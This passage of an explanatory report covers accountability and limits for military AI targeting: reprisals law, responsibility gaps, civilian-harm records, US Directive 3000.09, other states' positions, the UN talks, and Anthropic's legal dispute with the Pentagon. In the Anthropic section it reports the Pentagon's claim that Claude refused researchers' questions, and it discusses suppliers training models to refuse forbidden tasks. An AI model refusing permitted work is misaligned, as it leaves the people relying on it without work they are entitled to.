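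Retaliation after an attack has ended is usually a reprisal. The UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states must refrain from armed reprisals. In war, a belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy to stop breaking the law. The Geneva Conventions ban such acts against prisoners and the wounded, and Article 51(6) of Additional Protocol I extends the ban to all civilians. Britain reserved the right to depart from the ban in reply to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians, and the United States has objected to the article. According to the Red Cross's study of customary law, any reprisal that is still permitted must be a last resort and be decided at the highest level of government, and an automatic reprisal could hardly meet either condition.

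States may respond to lesser wrongs with countermeasures, which are breaches of their own obligations that stop short of force. A cyber reply that disables a server might qualify. But a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if its program hits the wrong country's server, the state has broken the law.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they can control. If a machine changes its own behaviour in ways that its makers and users cannot predict, none of them has the control that responsibility requires, so there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

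Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon attacking soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the more autonomous it is, the less its behaviour reflects their instructions. It seems unfair to blame the commander if he could not control what it attacked. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

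One reply is that commanders already answer for risks they cannot control in detail. An artillery officer doesn't know where each shell will land but does know how widely shells scatter. Similarly, a commander who uses a list knowing that about a tenth of the names are wrong has accepted that error rate, even though he can't predict which names are wrong. This argument works well for a program that has been tested, but less well for one whose error rate has changed without anyone noticing. Then the commander's fault may be that he did not check.

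The argument is also somewhat weaker when the software only recommends targets. People set Lavender's threshold, approved its list and ordered the strikes, but everyone involved has a partial excuse. The officer who set the threshold relied on later checks, the analyst relied on the score, the commander relied on the analyst, and the supplier says the customer's data was wrong. The person who gave final approval is the easiest to blame but may have had the least chance to discover the mistake.

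Criminal law often holds nobody responsible for a mistaken strike. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I make commanders answer for breaches by subordinates that they should have prevented, but a program cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person did. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. An officer who honestly believed that a civilian was a fighter usually had neither intent nor knowledge. This gap is older than AI. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike, in which people made the decisive errors. Software may widen the gap by giving an officer another reason to say that his belief was honest.

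Developers could in principle be sued over a defective product. American law gives military contractors a strong defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. This leaves some room for a claim over a flaw the contractor concealed, but not for one over outdated data that the armed forces entered.

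State responsibility is the most complete legal answer to who is accountable for errors. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, contains much the same rule. Deeks and colleagues argue that a state is as responsible for an algorithm as for its human agents, and must test it beforehand and supervise it in use. They add that a state cannot escape responsibility by saying it did not foresee what the algorithm would do. This settles who is responsible in claims between states, but it does much less for bereaved families, because foreign victims can rarely sue a state over its conduct in war. A payment from the treasury also may not deter the officers who made the decision.

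### Does anyone record what the software did?

All these forms of responsibility depend on evidence. A court or an investigator judges an attacker by the information available at the time, so it needs to know what the software displayed and who looked at it. In the al-Rawi case in Iraq, the American military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI.

Officials had been more forthcoming at the time. In 2024, Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported Central Command's chief technology officer as saying that algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes on 2 February that year. Both statements could be true if the command knew that its analysts were using the software that week but did not log the software's part in each strike. Shabibi writes that the number of strikes aided by Maven in Iraq and Syria remains classified.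 If the Pentagon has such a number, it must know more about at least some strikes than its spokesperson suggested.

The DoD inspector general's review shows that the records of civilian harm are in poor condition too. The review, which is not about AI, covers a 2022 Pentagon plan with 133 actions for preventing, investigating and responding to such harm. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives. The common database of incidents that the Pentagon scrapped had never worked. The Army had been building it to enter service on 1 October 2025 but stopped funding it, and user tests had found it unusable. The review also found that the Joint Staff had set no minimum standards for assessing harm, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer. Such a list would have been an obvious place to ask whether software had proposed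 the target.

The US Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the law, a stronger claim than the inspector general made. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that the department was complying because it had appointed the official the law calls for and its civilian protection centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general disagreed and left both recommendations open.

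The Intercept (2026) reports that, on the day the analysis came out, the top American commander in the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States could not corroborate reported strikes. That may be partly true in a country where it has no investigators, but it could still check its own targeting files against satellite images.

In a July 2026 letter, Crow and Warren (2026) and other members of Congress accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of gutting the work on civilian harm. In September, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate two reported AI failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. One was the use of outdated data at Minab. In the other, American forces reportedly called off an operation to intercept a target after false information,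 possibly invented by an AI system, appeared in intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific. The senators relied on press reports and released no independent evidence for either failure. An inspector general with full access could establish what the software contributed, if logs were kept.

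## What limits have governments and suppliers accepted?

The law leaves much to the attacker's judgement, including how much checking is feasible and how much doubt is acceptable. Some governments and companies have therefore set their own limits. The American directive on autonomous weapons is among the most detailed.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons from design to use. Its best-known requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vague, but others are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear what the operator has to do, what the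 machine will do, and how to switch functions off.

Suppose a company offers a drone that searches for missile launchers and attacks any it finds. Before development, three senior officials would have to verify that its design and planned use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. Before units received it, officials would also check that engineers could reprogram it quickly after a mistake and that somebody would monitor changes in its surroundings and data. If the company later taught the drone to attack fuel trucks, the drone would probably need a new review because its targets would differ substantially.

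The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is reasonable, since a weapon that never attacked would remove the risk but be useless. But it leaves officials to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include the supervised defences of staffed bases and crewed ships described earlier, semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. These weapons must still be tested. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles, cyberspace capabilities or systems that are not weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

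Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities when the department revised the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A weapon that selects human targets by itself could therefore be approved if it passed the review.

### American plans for more autonomy

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and described it in a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems.

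The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and holds commanders responsible whichever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement about present practice does not contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future.

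Letting software start attacks while a person only monitors them, instead of requiring a person to approve each one, would matter most when staff are overloaded. Some attacks that would have been delayed until someone approved them would then go ahead without anybody looking at them.

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It gives little detail on what the update should contain, beyond adopting AI systems deliberately and respecting the chain of command. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that initiates attacks while a human monitors them could meet that definition. The law firm Crowell thinks the update could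 bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare (*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, 2026).

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In mid-September people were still citing the 2023 text as the rule, and no revised version appears to have become public by 2 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

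Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, said that he could imagine AI determining what to hit but that people must be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but the planners' memo says that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

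The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers, with no mention of human control. A pilot can fly an uncrewed weapon remotely, so it need not be autonomous, but a force with far more drones than pilots has a strong reason to let software make more of the choices.

### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in June 2022 that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, though it did not rule out AI in weapons. A person could provide this involvement by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. Britain has argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate and that a new treaty is unnecessary.

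China has supported a ban in principle, but its definition of the weapons to be banned is very narrow. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable weapons as having five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the mission, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch would therefore fall outside the ban. In the 2022 paper, China treats autonomous weapons as acceptable if people keep control and can suspend them.

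Russia says existing law is sufficient. It accepts that people should keep control of autonomous weapons, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. This fits its objection, described earlier, to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

Israel told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that human judgment will always be part of any process involving them, and that autonomous functions could help forces obey the law by making attacks more precise. It also opposes a new treaty. Israel's statement on human judgment doesn't specify when that judgment takes place, so a commander could satisfy it by choosing an area and a type of target before launch.

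All four governments say that people should remain involved, but none of their positions sets a minimum amount of time or information for a decision to attack. The positions are mainly about weapons and are separate from the IDF's rules, described earlier, for analysts who use Lavender and the Gospel.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one state can block them. By 2026 its group of government experts had produced "elements for an instrument", which campaigners saw as a basis for negotiating a treaty. Before the review conference that November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate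 a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The Red Cross says that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' news item *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure for the middle of the review conference. The two counts may measure different things, because a state can support negotiations without committing itself to a binding result.

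The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, Yeni Şafak reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop" instead. After five days of talks, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

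Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding text was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The experts now have a deadline and a text to produce, which is an improvement on open-ended discussion. But the states that opposed a binding text can use the consensus rule to block one in two years, and any protocol would bind only the states that join it.

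Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention. States dissatisfied with the convention's rules on landmines did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban led many other states to destroy their stocks. An autonomous-weapons treaty might have less effect because it would be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines as they are destroyed, but a state could add a forbidden mode to a drone through a software update.

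Public opinion seems to favour restrictions. In an Ipsos poll conducted for campaigners in 28 countries around the end of 2020, about three in five adults opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and about one in five supported it. The question was about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, so the answers do not show what people think of software whose suggestions an officer approves.

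### Why a weapons treaty may leave out targeting software

A treaty on autonomous weapons has to define them, and most definitions require the system to attack without further human action. The UN experts' 2025 draft described a weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A program that proposes a house to bomb doesn't meet this definition if an officer approves the strike and a pilot carries it out. The definition in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also leaves out such programs.

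A small change in procedure can determine which rules apply. In the United States, a program that selected 1,000 houses a day and sent armed drones to attack them would need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. If an officer spent 20 seconds on each house and pressed a button to approve the attack, the program would count as decision support and would no longer need that approval, even though it might select the same houses. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons could therefore encourage a military to add an approver who checks very little.

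CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would apply weapons rules at the stage where many of the important choices are made. But states would need a way to separate targeting software from the maps, translation programs and databases that feed it, and they would have to let others ask questions about their intelligence systems. They already find it hard to agree on rules for drones, so diplomats have practical reasons to leave this software out of negotiations.

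At least one international text, the American-led 2023 declaration on military AI, explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It asks them to train staff to understand the limits of these systems and avoid automation bias, but it is not legally binding, and its published version dropped a promise on nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

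A supplier can also impose limits through a contract. In July 2025, Anthropic was one of four American AI companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic says it later asked to exclude two uses of Claude by the military, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so using them that way would endanger soldiers and civilians.

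In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, says that he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept and that the company refused the day before. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk under two laws. The declaration also affected contractors that used Claude in Pentagon work.

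The Pentagon's main argument is that it can't depend on a tool that might refuse to work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. If a model refused during a battle, people could die. The June memorandum made this concern general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

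Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The opinion, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, says that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The opinion's narrower description fits the record better, because American forces used Claude in the Iran war, reportedly to rank targets in Maven.

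Anthropic argues that the law behind the ruling is meant for hostile suppliers. In its request for a rehearing, the company says that the majority gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in an October brief. They argued that the Pentagon announced its conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that companies will drop safeguards if the government can punish them for having any (summarised in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

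Courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that the second law does not require the supplier to be malicious. The dissenting judge thought it does.

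Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still considered it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Neither ruling decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, although Anthropic had based its limit on that question.

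On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

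The Pentagon reasonably argues that a commander needs to know before an operation what a tool will do. But it could meet that need by testing the model, keeping a second supplier or declining to buy Claude, without requiring its contractors to drop Claude too. A weakness in Anthropic's position is that its limit on fully autonomous weapons does not prevent Claude from helping to choose targets for people to approve, where the model's errors could also kill civilians.

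### What other suppliers allow

Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other technology firms, including xAI and Google, on classified systems. In February 2025, Google had dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. By its account, the contract allows all lawful uses but states that its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This sounds close to Anthropic's limit, but it depends partly on department policy, which the Pentagon could loosen without changing the contract. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

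Suppliers may now find it harder to ask for further limits. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Crowell reads this as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower. It refers to the ability to block, degrade or secretly modify a system, and it lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year. A company negotiating a contract would still have good reason to worry about Crowell's reading.

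Even a supplier that keeps its limits may not know when a customer breaks them. Microsoft cut off Israel's Unit 8200 only after journalists reported the unit's surveillance.

### How the limits compare

| Limit | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the department, which can waive the senior review | No, unless the software is part of a weapon | No |
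| American targeting doctrine, April 2026 | It guides commanders | Yes | No, the text is not public |
| IDF directives on targeting tools | Yes, on its own staff, according to the IDF | Yes | No |
| American-led declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Planned UN instrument | Undecided | Probably not | Undecided |
| Anthropic's terms | Only on customers that accept them | Not if a person makes the final decision | Partly, by the supplier at most |

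The limits on targeting software are either voluntary or internal to the force that uses it. An internal rule can be strict, because an officer who breaks it may lose their job, but the same force writes the rule, interprets it and holds the evidence of any breach. For example, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it to publish which weapons it has approved or how often it has waived the directive's review.

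Contract limits are also difficult to check, because a supplier can see how customers use a model on its own servers but may see little once the model is on a classified network. The supplier could train the model to refuse forbidden tasks, which would enforce the limits without monitoring, but the Pentagon regards such refusals as a danger to its forces. As a compromise, the supplier and the military could agree on the forbidden tasks and test the refusals together before deployment, so that no commander is surprised by a refusal during an operation.

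Government auditors can examine military AI projects more closely than a supplier or another state can, but the Government Accountability Office's October review of ten such projects relied on what officials said about their own work. KJZZ reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and that officials on six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The division that helps teach staff those principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.
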